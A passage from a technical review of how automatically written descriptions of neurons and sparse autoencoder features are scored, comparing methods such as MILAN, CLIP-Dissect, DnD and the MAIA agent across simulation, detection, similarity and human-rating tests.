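Kopf and colleagues then compared three one-shot labelers on 50 random units in a late layer of each of six networks. Four of the networks were trained on ImageNet and two on Places365, a collection of scene photographs. The table gives the average AUC.

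| Network | MILAN | CLIP-Dissect | INVERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, ImageNet | 0.61 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| ResNet50, ImageNet | 0.44 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 0.53 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| DINO, ImageNet | 0.59 | 0.95 | 0.73 |
| DenseNet161, Places365 | 0.56 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| ResNet50, Places365 | 0.65 | 0.92 | 0.94 |

MILAN did not do much better than chance in any network, and its score of 0.44 is within the range that guessing could produce over 50 units. INVERT is ahead of CLIP-Dissect in four networks, but it chooses its labels by AUC, so this measure favors it. CLIP-Dissect is ahead in five of the six networks by mean activation difference.

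Beating MILAN is therefore weak evidence for a new method. On the ImageNet ResNet50, a method could beat it with labels only slightly better than random words. CLIP-Dissect and INVERT are much stronger baselines, and in MIT CSAIL's own test MAIA at best tied with CLIP-Dissect. CoSy's benchmark did not include MAIA.

CoSy probably exaggerates how bad MILAN is, though. In MIT CSAIL's photograph test, people who read MILAN's descriptions picked out a unit's exemplars far more often than chance, so the descriptions must contain some information that CoSy misses. Kopf and colleagues note that MILAN often produces phrases like "white areas" and "similar patterns", which an image generator can't draw well. They argue that this is partly a fault of the descriptions, which people should be able to understand. That criticism is fair for "similar patterns", but "white areas" is easy to understand.

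The same problem affects units in early layers, which tend to respond to colors and textures. In ResNet18, all the labelers scored lower on these units than on units in later layers. Either the descriptions were worse or the generator drew them badly, and the score alone can't show which.

### Why narrow descriptions score well

Pictures made from a description can show only what the description mentions. If a unit responds to pets but its label is "dog", every generated picture shows a dog and activates the unit. Pictures of cats could reveal the omission, but they appear only in the control set, where there are too few to affect the average.

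Consider again a unit that has an activation of 1 on 10 of 1,000 inputs and 0 on the rest. In Oikarinen and colleagues' version, which compares inputs that fit the description with all the others and doesn't divide by s, the mean activation difference is 1 for the correct description. For a description that covers only 5 of the 10 active inputs, it is

1 − 5/995 = 0.995

A description that covers only half of the inputs the unit responds to has a mean difference just half a percent lower, though its correlation falls from 1 to 0.71. A description that is too broad, fitting the 10 active inputs and 10 inactive ones, gets a mean difference of 0.5.

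CoSy doesn't detect even the half percent, because it compares every description with the same control set. If the controls have the same mix as the 1,000 inputs, the correct description and the narrow one both score (1 − 0.01) / 0.0995, or about 9.9. The broad one scores about 4.9. In effect, the test measures precision but not recall. Huang and colleagues avoided this by measuring recall separately, on real text.

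Precision is still worth measuring because simulation scoring often misses it. In an example from *SAEExplainer* (2026), Neuronpedia described one sparse autoencoder feature in a language model as responding to web development instructions, but texts written from that description did not activate it at all. Texts written from a description that named the programming language Dart and some of its components activated it strongly. The generated texts showed that the first description was much too broad, but they could not have shown whether the Dart description left something out.

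Generated inputs that are too similar can also fail to reveal that a description is too broad. An image generator asked for "animals" may draw mostly dogs and other familiar mammals, so a unit that responds only to dogs could seem to fit the label. Small test sets increase this risk. Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025) note in *FADE* that generated sets for language models typically have only 5 to 20 samples.

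MIT CSAIL's pooling of prompts partly corrects the bias toward narrow descriptions. Suppose a unit responds equally to trains and dogs. Two of its three labels are "dogs", and the third is "trains or dogs", which contributes four pictures of trains. The pool of 42 prompts then includes 25 without dogs, four of which show trains. If GPT-4 picks seven of the 25 at random as the worst fit for "dogs", it will pick about one train on average, which lowers the score by 16%. About a quarter of the time it will pick no trains, and "dogs" will get a perfect score. The average penalty is much larger than half a percent, but it depends on another label including the missing concept. The human experts, who were perhaps the most likely to include it, labeled only a quarter of the units.

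### Do agents gain from generated images?

Contrastive tests on generated pictures closely resemble how MAIA checks its own hypotheses. This suggests that agents benefit somewhat from these tests, but none of the studies measured this directly, and the indirect evidence is mixed.

Two results support the inference. MAIA roughly tied with CLIP-Dissect on MIT CSAIL's generated pictures but did worse than it on the UCSD group's photographs. LINE, which also experiments on generated pictures, did much better than DnD on such pictures but no better on photographs in the four ResNet networks. But in both cases the measures differed as well as the pictures, and the two tests of MAIA also used different networks.

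Other results suggest that the gain is small, at least for units that respond to recognizable objects. CLIP-Dissect and INVERT never use generated pictures, yet they scored 0.95 and 0.96 on ResNet50 in CoSy. DnD uses generated pictures to choose its labels, but it scored below CLIP-Dissect on such pictures in the study by Zaigrajew and colleagues. However, a bug affected DnD in two of the six networks. Output units also responded similarly to generated pictures and photographs. The gain also cannot explain MAIA's lead over MILAN when people matched descriptions to real images.

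Scoring the same descriptions on both kinds of input would answer the question. Puri and colleagues did this for language models, though not with an agent. Their "clarity" score compares activations on texts written from the description with activations on random natural text. Two other scores use only natural text, and a language model rates whether the concept is present in each text. "Responsiveness" measures whether texts with the concept activate the unit more than texts without it. "Purity" measures how consistently the strongest activations come from texts with the concept, so it falls when a description leaves out something the unit responds to.

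Which descriptions scored better depended on the kind of input. One set of descriptions for neurons in Llama-3.1-8B came from a model trained on descriptions that did well in simulation scoring. Puri and colleagues wrote their own descriptions of the same neurons from exemplars. These scored slightly lower on clarity, which is measured on generated texts, but much higher on responsiveness and purity.

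In one of their examples, generated texts were a stricter test than natural text. A feature responded to the phrase "under someone's belt", but its label was just "belt". The label scored high on responsiveness and purity in natural text, but most generated sentences about belts did not activate the feature. For another feature, which responded to several things, natural text showed that the label covered only the main one.

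### Detection and fuzzing

*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* introduced the two most common tests on held-out text, detection and fuzzing. In detection, a language model reads a description and a passage, and judges whether the passage activates the feature. In fuzzing, it judges whether particular marked words in the passage activate the feature. A description that names the right word but omits its context can score well on fuzzing and badly on detection, so the two scores together are more informative than either one.

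The paper compares ways of writing descriptions by scoring each feature's description on 100 passages that activate the feature and 100 that don't. The activating passages include ten from each tenth of the feature's activation range, so the score covers weak activations as well as strong ones. With Llama 3.1 70B as the judge and 100 passages per feature, scoring 100,000 features costs an estimated $588 by detection and $676 by fuzzing. Simulation costs between $3,600 and $18,700, depending on how the simulator makes its predictions.

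On the wider range of passages, descriptions based only on the strongest examples were better at ruling out inactive passages but missed more of the weaker activations. When the describing model was given examples from the whole range, its descriptions scored higher on average, though some became too broad. A one-shot labeler can therefore produce less narrow descriptions from a better selection of recorded examples, without running any experiments.

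Random inactive passages make detection lenient toward broad descriptions, while generated inputs have the opposite bias. The table applies three scores to the unit active on 10 of 1,000 inputs, assuming the judge makes no mistakes. The detection score averages accuracy on active inputs and accuracy on random inactive inputs.

| Description | Correlation | Mean activation difference | Detection |
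|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Too narrow: fits 5 of the 10 | 0.71 | 0.995 | 0.75 |
| Too broad: fits the 10 and 10 others | 0.70 | 0.5 | 0.995 |

The broad description wrongly fits only 10 of the 990 inactive inputs, so it gets 99% of them right. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) looked for such errors in practice, using regular expressions (exact text patterns) as the correct answers. About half of the features had nearly perfect descriptions, with F1 scores of at least 99.5%. The other half had descriptions with high recall but low precision, to varying degrees. The paper gives the example of a hypothetical feature that activates on "Tom" only after "Hello". If "Tom" always follows "Hello" in the dataset, the description will probably be just "Tom", and no passage in the dataset can show that this is wrong.

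Detection scores for individual features are also noisy. Van der Ben and colleagues, who found that simulation scores depended heavily on the choice of examples, ran the same analysis on detection and fuzzing. In the table, as before, 1 means fully stable scores and 0 means noise.

| What changed | Detection, Pythia-160M | Detection, Apertus-8B | Fuzzing, Pythia-160M | Fuzzing, Apertus-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
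| The random draw of activating examples | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.35 | 0.16 |
| The collection of texts | 0.15 | 0.41 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| The model that wrote the descriptions | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.30 | 0.13 |
| The wording of the descriptions | 0.82 | 0.93 | 0.24 | 0.27 |

Detection was the steadiest of the four scores tested, but drawing new examples still changed most of the differences between features. Fuzzing scores changed a great deal even when only the wording of the descriptions changed. This could distort a comparison between agents and labelers, because the two word their descriptions differently.

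Fuzzing looked better in the paper that introduced it, where its scores for 81 features had a rank correlation of 0.69 with people's ratings, compared with 0.59 for detection. But the raters judged how well a description suited a given text, so their ratings are weak evidence of whether the score would stay the same after rewording. Fuzzing also has the shortcut that Chen found in Neuronpedia's data, where the position of the marks reveals the answer. Chen shows mathematically that the shortcut would disappear if the marks on inactive texts followed the same pattern as those on active ones, but has not built such a test.

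### Harder negatives

*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, rates correct predictions on unseen positive and negative examples as moderate evidence for a description. Stronger evidence requires hard negatives, which are inputs that resemble the positive ones but don't activate the unit, and proof that the description distinguishes the unit from similar ones. By that standard, MIT CSAIL's test with photographs gives moderate evidence, because the wrong answers were random images. The UCSD group's study came closer to the stronger kind because its sampling favored images that SigLIP scored as matching the description, including some that did not activate the unit.

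One way to find hard negatives is to look for sentences similar to the activating ones, as Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) do in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*. These sentences are more likely than random ones to show that a description is too broad.

*Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (2026) selects texts by activation instead. Its test for each feature has 20 texts that activate the feature above a threshold, 10 that don't activate it at all, and 10 near misses that activate it only below the threshold. Near misses probably share some of the feature's subject matter, so they are harder than random text. But a description that correctly covers weak activations will lose points on them. Generated inputs are most useful for rare features, because real text may not contain enough examples. Even in 16 million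 held-out tokens, some of the rarest features had no activating passages left for a second round.

A description also shouldn't fit other units equally well. In *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, McCann (2026) examined 722 features that experts had labeled by hand, drawn from two language models. The features had only 235 different labels, and 82.1% of them shared a label with at least one other feature. The label "plural nouns" alone covered 101 features in 18 layers. On average, a label narrowed the possibilities to the equivalent of about seven features. Detection can't reveal this overlap because it tests each feature separately. If two features activate on the same texts and have the same label, they get the same score.

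McCann proposes a test that compares a feature f with the eight features whose activations overlap with it most. For each of these neighbors g, a language model sees f's description with a text that activates only f and another that activates only g. The score is

S = average over g of P(the model rates f's text as the better fit)

A label that suits both features equally well scores about 0.5. With four pairs of texts for each neighbor, the test takes about 32 times as much computation as detection. McCann describes the procedure but has not run it.

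Shared labels can be accurate, since many features may really respond to plural nouns, particularly in different layers. McCann also suggests a correction that takes less compute, which is to divide a feature's detection score by the number of features that share its label. That would divide the score for "plural nouns" by 101 however accurate the label was. It would also favor longer descriptions, such as MAIA's, because two long descriptions are unlikely to match word for word even when they mean the same thing. The comparison with similar features avoids this problem, since extra words help only if they distinguish the texts.

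Other tests have a model compare inputs directly. In Zhang and Wang's ranking test, a model orders three held-out texts by how strongly they activate a feature. They ran the test on more than 28,000 features from over 600 sparse autoencoders. Guessing would give the right order one time in six. With the descriptions, the model was right 64.1% of the time for most features, but only 61.8% for the quarter of features that contributed most to the layer's activity. An average that counts every feature equally therefore slightly overstates how well the descriptions cover what the network is doing.

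Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, built a harder test from pairs of real images. The network represents the two images in each pair similarly, but one activates the feature much more strongly. GPT-5.6-Terra has to pick that image, and guessing would be right half the time. The researchers tested features from two vision networks on four sets of images, with 1,000 features in each benchmark and five pairs per feature.

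GPT-5.6-Terra also wrote the descriptions, in a single pass from images that activated the features strongly. Using only these descriptions, it picked the right image 71% to 74% of the time on ImageNet, but only 59% to 63% on collections of birds and cars, where the differences are subtler. AUC also measures how often the stronger of two inputs ranks first, so these results are roughly comparable with the AUC of 0.95 that CLIP-Dissect reached in CoSy. The features and labelers differ, but much of the gap probably comes from the choice of negatives, since a description like "bird" easily separates birds from random photographs but doesn't help choose between two birds.

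The descriptions accounted for only part of GPT-5.6-Terra's errors. It was more accurate in every case when it saw the strongly activating images instead of a description, but usually by less than 6 points. Adding images that barely activated the feature raised its accuracy by another 2 to 7 points. Gu and colleagues also strengthened or weakened the feature inside the network and turned the result back into a picture. Adding these pictures to both kinds of recorded image raised accuracy by at most 2 points, and in one of the eight cases lowered it slightly.

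## Agreement with human-written labels

Agreement scores compare a description with a label that a person wrote for the same unit, whereas simulation scoring and contrastive tests compare it with the unit's activations. Once the labels exist, this takes little computation and no access to the network, but it works only if the person's label is right. Most of these labels come from people who looked at a unit's exemplars for about half a minute, while an agent may have run many experiments before writing its description.

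### How people labeled 20,000 units

The labels for hidden units in this debate come mostly from MILANNOTATIONS, a set of 60,000 descriptions that Hernandez and colleagues collected for *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* and used to train MILAN. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk saw a unit's 15 exemplars with the most active regions highlighted. Their instructions were to summarize in one sentence everything inside those regions, which might show one thing or several. To qualify, each worker had to pick the best description for two test units.

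Each label took about 30 seconds to write and cost 8 cents, so three labels per unit cost 24 cents. Researchers can reuse these labels to score any number of methods. By comparison, *Beyond Top Activations* budgeted about $2.20 to estimate the correlation of a single description.

For one unit, the three workers wrote "the legs of animals", "legs of birds and animals" and "upper portion of animal legs". For another, they wrote "chains, poles and animals", "long, thin objects" and "brown snakes". All three of these may be fair summaries of the same 15 pictures, but a method that produced "brown snakes" would match only one of the three labels.

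### Scoring with BERTScore

Hernandez and colleagues compared descriptions with these labels using BERTScore, a measure from research on machine translation and image captions. Older measures count shared words and phrases, so they penalize paraphrases. In an example from *BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019), two of the older measures rate "people like visiting places abroad" as closer to "people like foreign cars" than "consumers prefer imported cars" is.

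BERTScore compares meanings instead. A language model turns each word into a list of numbers that also reflects the words around it, and the cosine similarity of two lists measures how close the words are in meaning. If the human label has the words x₁ to xₙ and the method's description has the words y₁ to yₘ, then

recall = (1/n) Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(xᵢ, yⱼ)

precision = (1/m) Σⱼ maxᵢ cos(xᵢ, yⱼ)

Each formula pairs every word of one text with its closest match in the other and averages the similarities. The final score is the F1 of the two averages, recall and precision. Both measure how closely the words match and don't depend on which inputs activate the unit.

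Even unrelated sentences get high raw scores, so Zhang and colleagues also offer a rescaled version. They compute the average score b of a million random sentence pairs and convert a raw score s to (s − b) / (1 − b). Unrelated texts then score about 0 and identical ones score 1.

The scores for MILAN are probably rescaled, since many are far below the usual raw range. The table gives results for networks that were not used to train MILAN. The "captioner" is MILAN without the penalty on phrases that fit almost any unit. Compositional Explanations is an older method that joins concepts from a fixed list with "and", "or" and "not".

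| Network and training images | Annotators with each other | Compositional Explanations | Network Dissection | Captioner | MILAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, ImageNet | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.38 |
| AlexNet, Places365 | 0.27 | 0.02 | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.37 |
| ResNet-152, ImageNet | 0.21 | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.35 |
| ResNet-152, Places365 | 0.17 | 0.03 | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.31 |

Compositional Explanations scores near zero partly because its labels are logical formulas, and people don't write labels that way. Other differences in style could also lower a score. The workers' labels average 4.5 words and MILAN's 2.7, so an agent that writes long, detailed descriptions might lose points for length alone.

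In all four networks, MILAN's descriptions match the annotators' labels more closely than those labels match one another. This doesn't mean that MILAN describes the units better than people do. When a unit has several human labels, the BERTScore software reports only the score for the label closest to the description, according to its release notes on PyUp, a site that tracks software packages. If a description scores 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 against three labels, the result is 0.4 rather than the average of 0.23. This would explain much of MILAN's lead if Hernandez and colleagues gave the software all three labels at once. MILAN had also learned its phrasing from the same group of workers. Hernandez and colleagues present the results as a sanity check, not as direct evidence that MILAN is reliable.

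### What similarity scores can separate

Output units give a cleaner test of the measures, because each unit's class name can serve as its human label. Bai and colleagues compared the class names of ResNet-50's 1,000 output units with the labels from MILAN and DnD. Oikarinen and Weng had already made the same kind of comparison with other methods.

Besides BERTScore, the table includes two measures that turn each phrase into a single list of numbers, called an embedding, and take the cosine similarity of the two lists. One uses CLIP's text network and the other uses MPNet, a model for comparing sentences.

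| Method | BERTScore | CLIP similarity | MPNet similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| MILAN | 0.821 | 0.708 | 0.279 |
| DnD | 0.829 | 0.760 | 0.459 |
| Network Dissection | not reported | 0.693 | 0.295 |
| CLIP-Dissect, 20,000 common words | not reported | 0.790 | 0.526 |
| CLIP-Dissect, list of class names | not reported | 0.990 | 0.975 |

DnD is barely ahead of MILAN on BERTScore but far ahead on MPNet similarity, partly because raw BERTScores fall in a narrow range. The software's download page, PyPI's *PyTorch implementation of BERT score*, gives an example in which a raw score of 0.959 becomes 0.759 after rescaling, which implies that random pairs of English sentences score about 0.83. If Bai and colleagues used the same language model, DnD's rescaled score would be −0.02 and MILAN's −0.06, so both methods' labels would match the class names slightly less well than random sentences match each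 other.

That comparison is rough, because a word has more chances of a good match in a long sentence than in a label of two or three words. But the MPNet scores show that DnD's labels contain information about the classes that BERTScore barely reflects.

The measures can also rank labels differently. In a test on 26 output units, Bai and colleagues replaced GPT-3.5, the language model that DnD uses to summarize captions, with LLaMA 2. The MPNet similarity rose from 0.140 to 0.473, while BERTScore fell from 0.817 to 0.811.

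A more basic limitation of all three measures is that they show how closely two phrases are related, but related phrases can fit very different sets of inputs. "Dog" and "animal" are close in meaning, yet "animal" is a poor description of a unit that responds only to dogs. A similarity score also can't show whether a label is too broad or too narrow.

### A constant label that beat every method

Bai and colleagues also scored three methods against MILANNOTATIONS, using 103 hidden units in ResNet-152. They chose units for which at least two of the three human labels were similar, so the labels should have been among the more reliable ones. For comparison, they gave every unit the same label, "depictions".

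| Measure | MILAN | CLIP-Dissect | DnD | "depictions" | Annotators with each other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP similarity | 0.770 | 0.739 | 0.777 | 0.786 | 0.788 |
| MPNet similarity | 0.139 | 0.197 | 0.109 | 0.250 | 0.122 |
| BERTScore | 0.847 | 0.837 | 0.849 | 0.854 | 0.848 |

On average, a word that contains no information about any unit scored better than all three methods on all three measures. When three people describe a unit differently, the label closest to all three descriptions is a vague one. The ranking of the methods also depended on the measure, and CLIP-Dissect came last of the three on two measures and first on the other. Bai and colleagues conclude that the human-written labels are too noisy to be treated as the right answers.

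The similarity measures are also part of the problem. MPNet rated "depictions" as twice as close to the human labels as those labels were to one another, although two human labels that both mention snakes clearly have more in common with each other than with "depictions".

Vague labels don't always score highest. In the last of the four layers, where units tend to respond to recognizable objects, DnD scored slightly higher than "depictions" on CLIP similarity and BERTScore. Penalizing vague phrases also raised MILAN's score in all four networks in the earlier table, but that comparison did not include a constant label, which might have outscored MILAN there too.

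None of these studies tested an agent. An agent's score would have been a poor measure of the value of its experiments, since experiments mostly make a description more specific, and a specific description can easily score below "depictions".

### Class names as the right answer

Class names avoid the noise of human annotation and don't depend on exemplars. When Oikarinen and Weng ran CLIP-Dissect with a set of small pictures that includes no birds or dogs, it still gave the correct species for 22 of 59 bird units and the correct breed for 46 of 118 dog units. It identified two heron units from pictures of dolphins and dinosaurs. An annotator who saw those pictures would have written about dolphins or dinosaurs, and "heron" would have counted as a mistake.

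Methods that choose descriptions from a list have an advantage in this test if the list contains the answers. CLIP-Dissect's MPNet similarity rose from 0.526 to 0.975 when its list changed from common words to the class names. Bai and colleagues therefore left out CLIP-Dissect and Network Dissection and compared DnD only with MILAN.

That also removed DnD's strongest competitor, CLIP-Dissect, which had scored higher than DnD on both embedding measures even with the list of common words. The figures are probably comparable, because MILAN's scores are identical in the two papers. But the word list includes some class names, so the comparison still favors CLIP-Dissect somewhat.

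A method that does well on output units may do worse on hidden ones, for three reasons:

- Training pushes an output unit to respond to one thing that already has a name. Nothing pushes a hidden unit to do so. CLIP-Dissect named nearly all the output units correctly when it chose from the class names, but two raters who checked its labels for random hidden units gave them an average of only 0.655 out of 1.
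- Researchers can tune a method to the test. Oikarinen and Weng chose CLIP-Dissect's matching rule because it did best on output units.
- A class name describes what the unit is supposed to detect, which may differ from what it does detect. Cows often appear on green grass, so a classifier's "cow" unit may also respond to grass. An agent that discovered this and reported it would match the class name less well than a method that just wrote "cow".

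Oikarinen and Weng tried to extend the idea to hidden units. For each image, they found the unit in the last hidden layer that contributed most to the network's prediction, and guessed the class whose name was closest to that unit's label. The guess was right for 10.3% of images with CLIP-Dissect's labels, 3.4% with Network Dissection's and 2.3% with MILAN's. With 1,000 classes, random guessing would be right 0.1% of the time.

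Bai and colleagues started from the name of a new class, found the hidden unit whose label was closest to it, and measured how well that unit's activations picked out pictures of the class. The average AUC was between 0.70 and 0.74 for DnD and between 0.59 and 0.65 for MILAN. Because this test uses activations, it is better evidence than similarity alone. But neither test can show whether a label is good when the unit responds to something no class is named after, such as a texture.

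### Ratings of exemplars

People can also judge a method's label against a unit's exemplars instead of writing their own. In the study behind the 0.655 average, two raters saw the ten strongest images for each of 500 hidden units and decided whether CLIP-Dissect's label matched them. A "yes" counted as 1, a "maybe" as 0.5 and a "no" as 0. The raters gave the same answer for 68.4% of the units and opposite answers (one yes, one no) for only 2.4%. They agreed much more than the MILANNOTATIONS workers did, probably because judging a label leaves less room for variation than writing one.

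Oikarinen and Weng then ran a larger study on Mechanical Turk, with three raters per unit and a scale from 1 to 5. CLIP-Dissect's labels averaged 3.57, while randomly chosen words averaged 2.61. That is close to the middle of the scale, so a rating of 3 on such a scale is very weak evidence that a label is good.

Bai and colleagues used the same approach to compare four methods on 800 units in ResNet-50 and 200 in ResNet-18. For each unit, three workers each rated all four labels from 1 to 5 and picked the best, which gave 3,000 responses. Bai and colleagues discarded responses in which the pick was not among the worker's highest-rated labels, which left 2,187.

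| Method | ResNet-50, average rating | ResNet-50, picked as best | ResNet-18, average rating | ResNet-18, picked as best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network Dissection | 3.14 | 13% | 3.33 | 13% |
| MILAN | 3.21 | 13% | 3.14 | 13% |
| CLIP-Dissect | 3.67 | 23% | 3.52 | 19% |
| DnD | 4.15 | 51% | 4.14 | 55% |

DnD won easily, but the raters saw only images that activated the unit. Oikarinen and colleagues show that such ratings measure only recall, so a label loses no points for being too broad. For example, the label "depictions", taken literally, fits all ten exemplars of every unit.

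Raters would probably mark down such an empty label, and asking them to pick the best of four encourages them to prefer specific ones. But they can't tell from the exemplars alone how specific a label should be. Broad labels are also a problem for DnD, which tends to produce labels like "patterned items" when a unit has no clear concept.

Labels that cover only the strongest activations pass just as easily. Oikarinen and Weng found that CLIP-Dissect's labels usually suited the 0.1% of images that activated a neuron most, while images from the top 1% and 5% often showed something only loosely related. This is partly because a single class makes up only 0.1% of ImageNet's validation set, so even a perfect detector for one class would run out of matching images after that. Labels for colors fit the lower-ranked images better, since far more images contain a given color.

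These blind spots may explain why DnD lost its lead over CLIP-Dissect in *Beyond Top Activations*, although the two studies also covered different layers.

The choice of exemplars also affects the result. Bai and colleagues ranked images by the unit's average activation across each image, as CLIP-Dissect does. They acknowledge that ranking by the highest activation at any point in the image would probably have been fairer to MILAN, and advise taking such comparisons "with a grain of salt".

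### What annotators could not see

Kopf and colleagues object that comparing a description with an annotator's label mainly tests whether the description fits the images that activate the unit most strongly, which may not represent the unit's overall behavior. If so, an agent could lose points for learning more about the unit than the annotators did.

Oikarinen and Weng describe a unit in the first layer of ResNet-152 that shows how this could happen. CLIP-Dissect labeled it "underwater". They think it probably responds to blue, which is much more plausible for a first-layer unit because it processes only a few pixels at a time. The human annotators made the same mistake. An agent could have settled the question by testing a picture of a blue wall, but if it had then written "blue", it would have agreed less with the human labels than CLIP-Dissect did.

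Highlighting the active regions prevents some of these mistakes. If only the necktie is highlighted in each portrait, an annotator will probably write "neckties". But highlighting can't help with the blue unit, because the highlighted water is also blue. It also can't reveal a weaker response to something that none of the 15 exemplars shows.

Human labels can still help test whether a description is intelligible, since agreement with one suggests that the description uses words a person might choose for the same pictures. Researchers can test this more directly by having people use the description, as MIT CSAIL did when it asked them to pick out a unit's exemplars. However, an intelligible description can still be inaccurate, and Bai and colleagues warn that a convincing but unreliable explanation could lead someone to trust an unsafe model.

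People who can run experiments, like the experts in MIT CSAIL's study, should write better reference labels than people who see only exemplars. But their labels are slow to produce, and even published expert explanations have contained errors. We also can't tell how far MIT CSAIL's experts would have agreed with one another, because only one expert labeled each unit.

MIT CSAIL's predictive test did not use the expert labels as the correct answers, so a method could score higher than an expert whose label was wrong.

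## Does experimenting help when the model is the same?

MAIA's lead over MILAN could come from its experiments or from the stronger model it runs on. Testing this requires having one model describe the same units with and without experiments.

Schwettmann and colleagues compared GPT-4 with and without experiments on the artificial functions in FIND. Experiments helped with functions that imitate complex parts of a network but not with those that imitate single units. Later studies made similar comparisons on real networks, and their results vary widely. Much of the variation comes from what information the model was given when it could not experiment, and from whether the agent had already used the final score to improve its descriptions.

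### MAIA without some of its tools

MIT CSAIL tested three altered versions of MAIA. One could look at exemplars but not generate images, one could generate images but not look at exemplars, and one generated images with DALL-E 3 instead of Stable Diffusion. The researchers scored them with the predictive test on the quarter of the units that experts had also labeled, about 25 per network. They report that removing either tool lowered MAIA's average score, so MAIA did best when it began with exemplars and then tested generated images.

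The paper's appendix lists the average activations under the headings "ImageNet", "SD-v1.5" and "DALL-E 3". The table below gives the difference between the positive and neutral averages.

| Network | ImageNet | SD-v1.5 | DALL-E 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 1.99 | 2.23 | 3.11 |
| DINO | 1.85 | 2.21 | 2.15 |
| CLIP-RN50 | 0.44 | 1.87 | 2.44 |

The "ImageNet" column must be the version with exemplars only, but "SD-v1.5" (Stable Diffusion) could be either the version without exemplars or the complete system. The neutral averages in the "SD-v1.5" column are 1.33, −0.23 and 1.75, and those for the complete system over all 100 units are 1.33, −0.22 and 1.75, once the misprint for DINO is corrected. This close match suggests that the column shows the complete system. If so, the table has no results for generated images alone.

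On that reading, experiments improved GPT-4V's descriptions by 0.24 in ResNet-152, 0.36 in DINO and 1.43 in CLIP-RN50. With so few units, the two smaller gains could be due to chance.

The figures also allow a rough estimate of how much the stronger model contributed to MAIA's lead over MILAN, which scored 1.57, 1.35 and 1.05 in the same three networks. In ResNet-152 and DINO, GPT-4V with exemplars alone closes about three fifths of the gap between MILAN and MAIA. In CLIP-RN50 it scores below MILAN, so the whole lead would come from the experiments. This is only an estimate, because MILAN's scores cover all 100 units.

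According to the final version of MIT CSAIL's paper, DALL-E 3 generated the pictures for the predictive test. The version of MAIA that used DALL-E 3 had therefore experimented on pictures from the same generator, which may explain part of its higher scores. The researchers attribute those scores to better tools.

### Dogs and their backgrounds

In a second experiment, which does not depend on the predictive test, MIT CSAIL researchers trained an image classifier, ResNet-18, to recognize four dog breeds in a dataset called Spawrious. In the training pictures, each breed usually appears against one type of background, such as a beach or snow. In the test pictures the pairings change, so a classifier that has learned the backgrounds makes mistakes.

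The researchers wanted to find units that respond to a breed whatever the background. They picked the 50 most informative of the 512 units in the final layer, using a penalty that sets most of a classifier's weights to zero. MAIA then experimented on each of the 50 and judged whether the unit responded to a single breed in all settings. It kept 22 units, and the researchers trained a simple classifier on those. They also trained simple classifiers on units chosen in other ways.

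| How the units were chosen | Units | Accuracy with changed backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| All units, original classifier | 512 | 73.1% |
| Penalty | 50 | 77.9% |
| Stricter penalty | 22 | 75.7% |
| At random from the 50 | 22 | 70.5% |
| MILAN | 23 | 78.6% |
| GPT-4V reading exemplars | 23 | 69.0% |
| MAIA | 22 | 83.7% |
| Penalty, with balanced pictures | 147 | 83.0% |
| Stricter penalty, with balanced pictures | 22 | 86.5% |

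With the same underlying model, experiments raised accuracy by 14.7 points. GPT-4V did no better than random choice when it worked from exemplars, because they came from pictures in which breed and background were correlated. A unit that responds to corgis can therefore have the same exemplars as one that responds to the corgis' usual background. MAIA could generate a corgi in several settings and test whether the unit still responded.

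The size of the gain is uncertain. MILAN's choice of units from exemplars scored almost ten points higher than GPT-4V's, even though MILAN used a weaker model. This suggests that luck matters a lot when a method picks about 22 units from 50. The accuracy of random choices varied by about 5 points. If that figure is a standard deviation, two random choices would typically differ by about 7 points, half of MAIA's lead over GPT-4V.

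The conditions also suited MAIA. Stable Diffusion 1.4 generated all the images in the dataset, and MAIA used version 1.5 to generate images for its experiments, so its images probably looked much like those the classifier was trained on. MAIA's instructions listed the five environments in the data, but not which breed was paired with which environment. MAIA only had to decide whether each unit was reliable, which is easier than describing everything the unit responds to.

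The last two rows of the table show another solution. With 320 pictures balanced across breeds and backgrounds, the penalty alone did about as well as MAIA or better. Experiments were valuable here because they supplied combinations that the recorded data lacked, so an agent has less to add when the data already contains them.

### When both versions get experimental results

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* compares an agent with a one-pass system that also receives experimental results. Both run on Claude Opus 4.1, and both explain the parts of circuits in language models. A circuit is a group of components that together carry out one task, such as continuing "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The study covers six circuits from earlier research, two of which perform this task in different models.

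Of the 143 components in these circuits, 139 are attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. An attention head outputs a long list of numbers rather than a single number, so the results may not apply to descriptions of single units such as neurons and features.

The agent could use three main tools:

- Attention patterns show which earlier tokens a head draws on.
- The logit lens translates the network's intermediate state into the words it currently favors.
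- Activation patching replaces a component's output with its output on a different prompt and measures how the network's prediction changes.

The agent began with attention patterns and logit-lens results for ten prompts. It then wrote its own prompts and chose its own tests, averaging 14.2 tool calls and 4.5 rounds per component. For the one-pass system, the researchers ran all the tools on ten prompts, using ten randomly chosen alternative prompts for patching. Claude then wrote a description from the results.

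A second model, GPT-5, judged each description by picking the published explanation that fitted it best from those for the same circuit. The agent and the one-pass system did about equally well, and neither consistently matched the human experts.

This is evidence that Claude gained little from choosing the experiments itself. Experiments may still be useful, because the one-pass system also had results from causal tests, which MILAN and OpenAI's explainer don't receive. Running the same preselected tests on every unit may provide much of what an agent finds, at least when researchers already know which tests suit the task.

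### Problems with the published answers

The agent might still have written better descriptions without scoring higher. The researchers discuss several reasons why comparing them with published explanations could hide such a difference.

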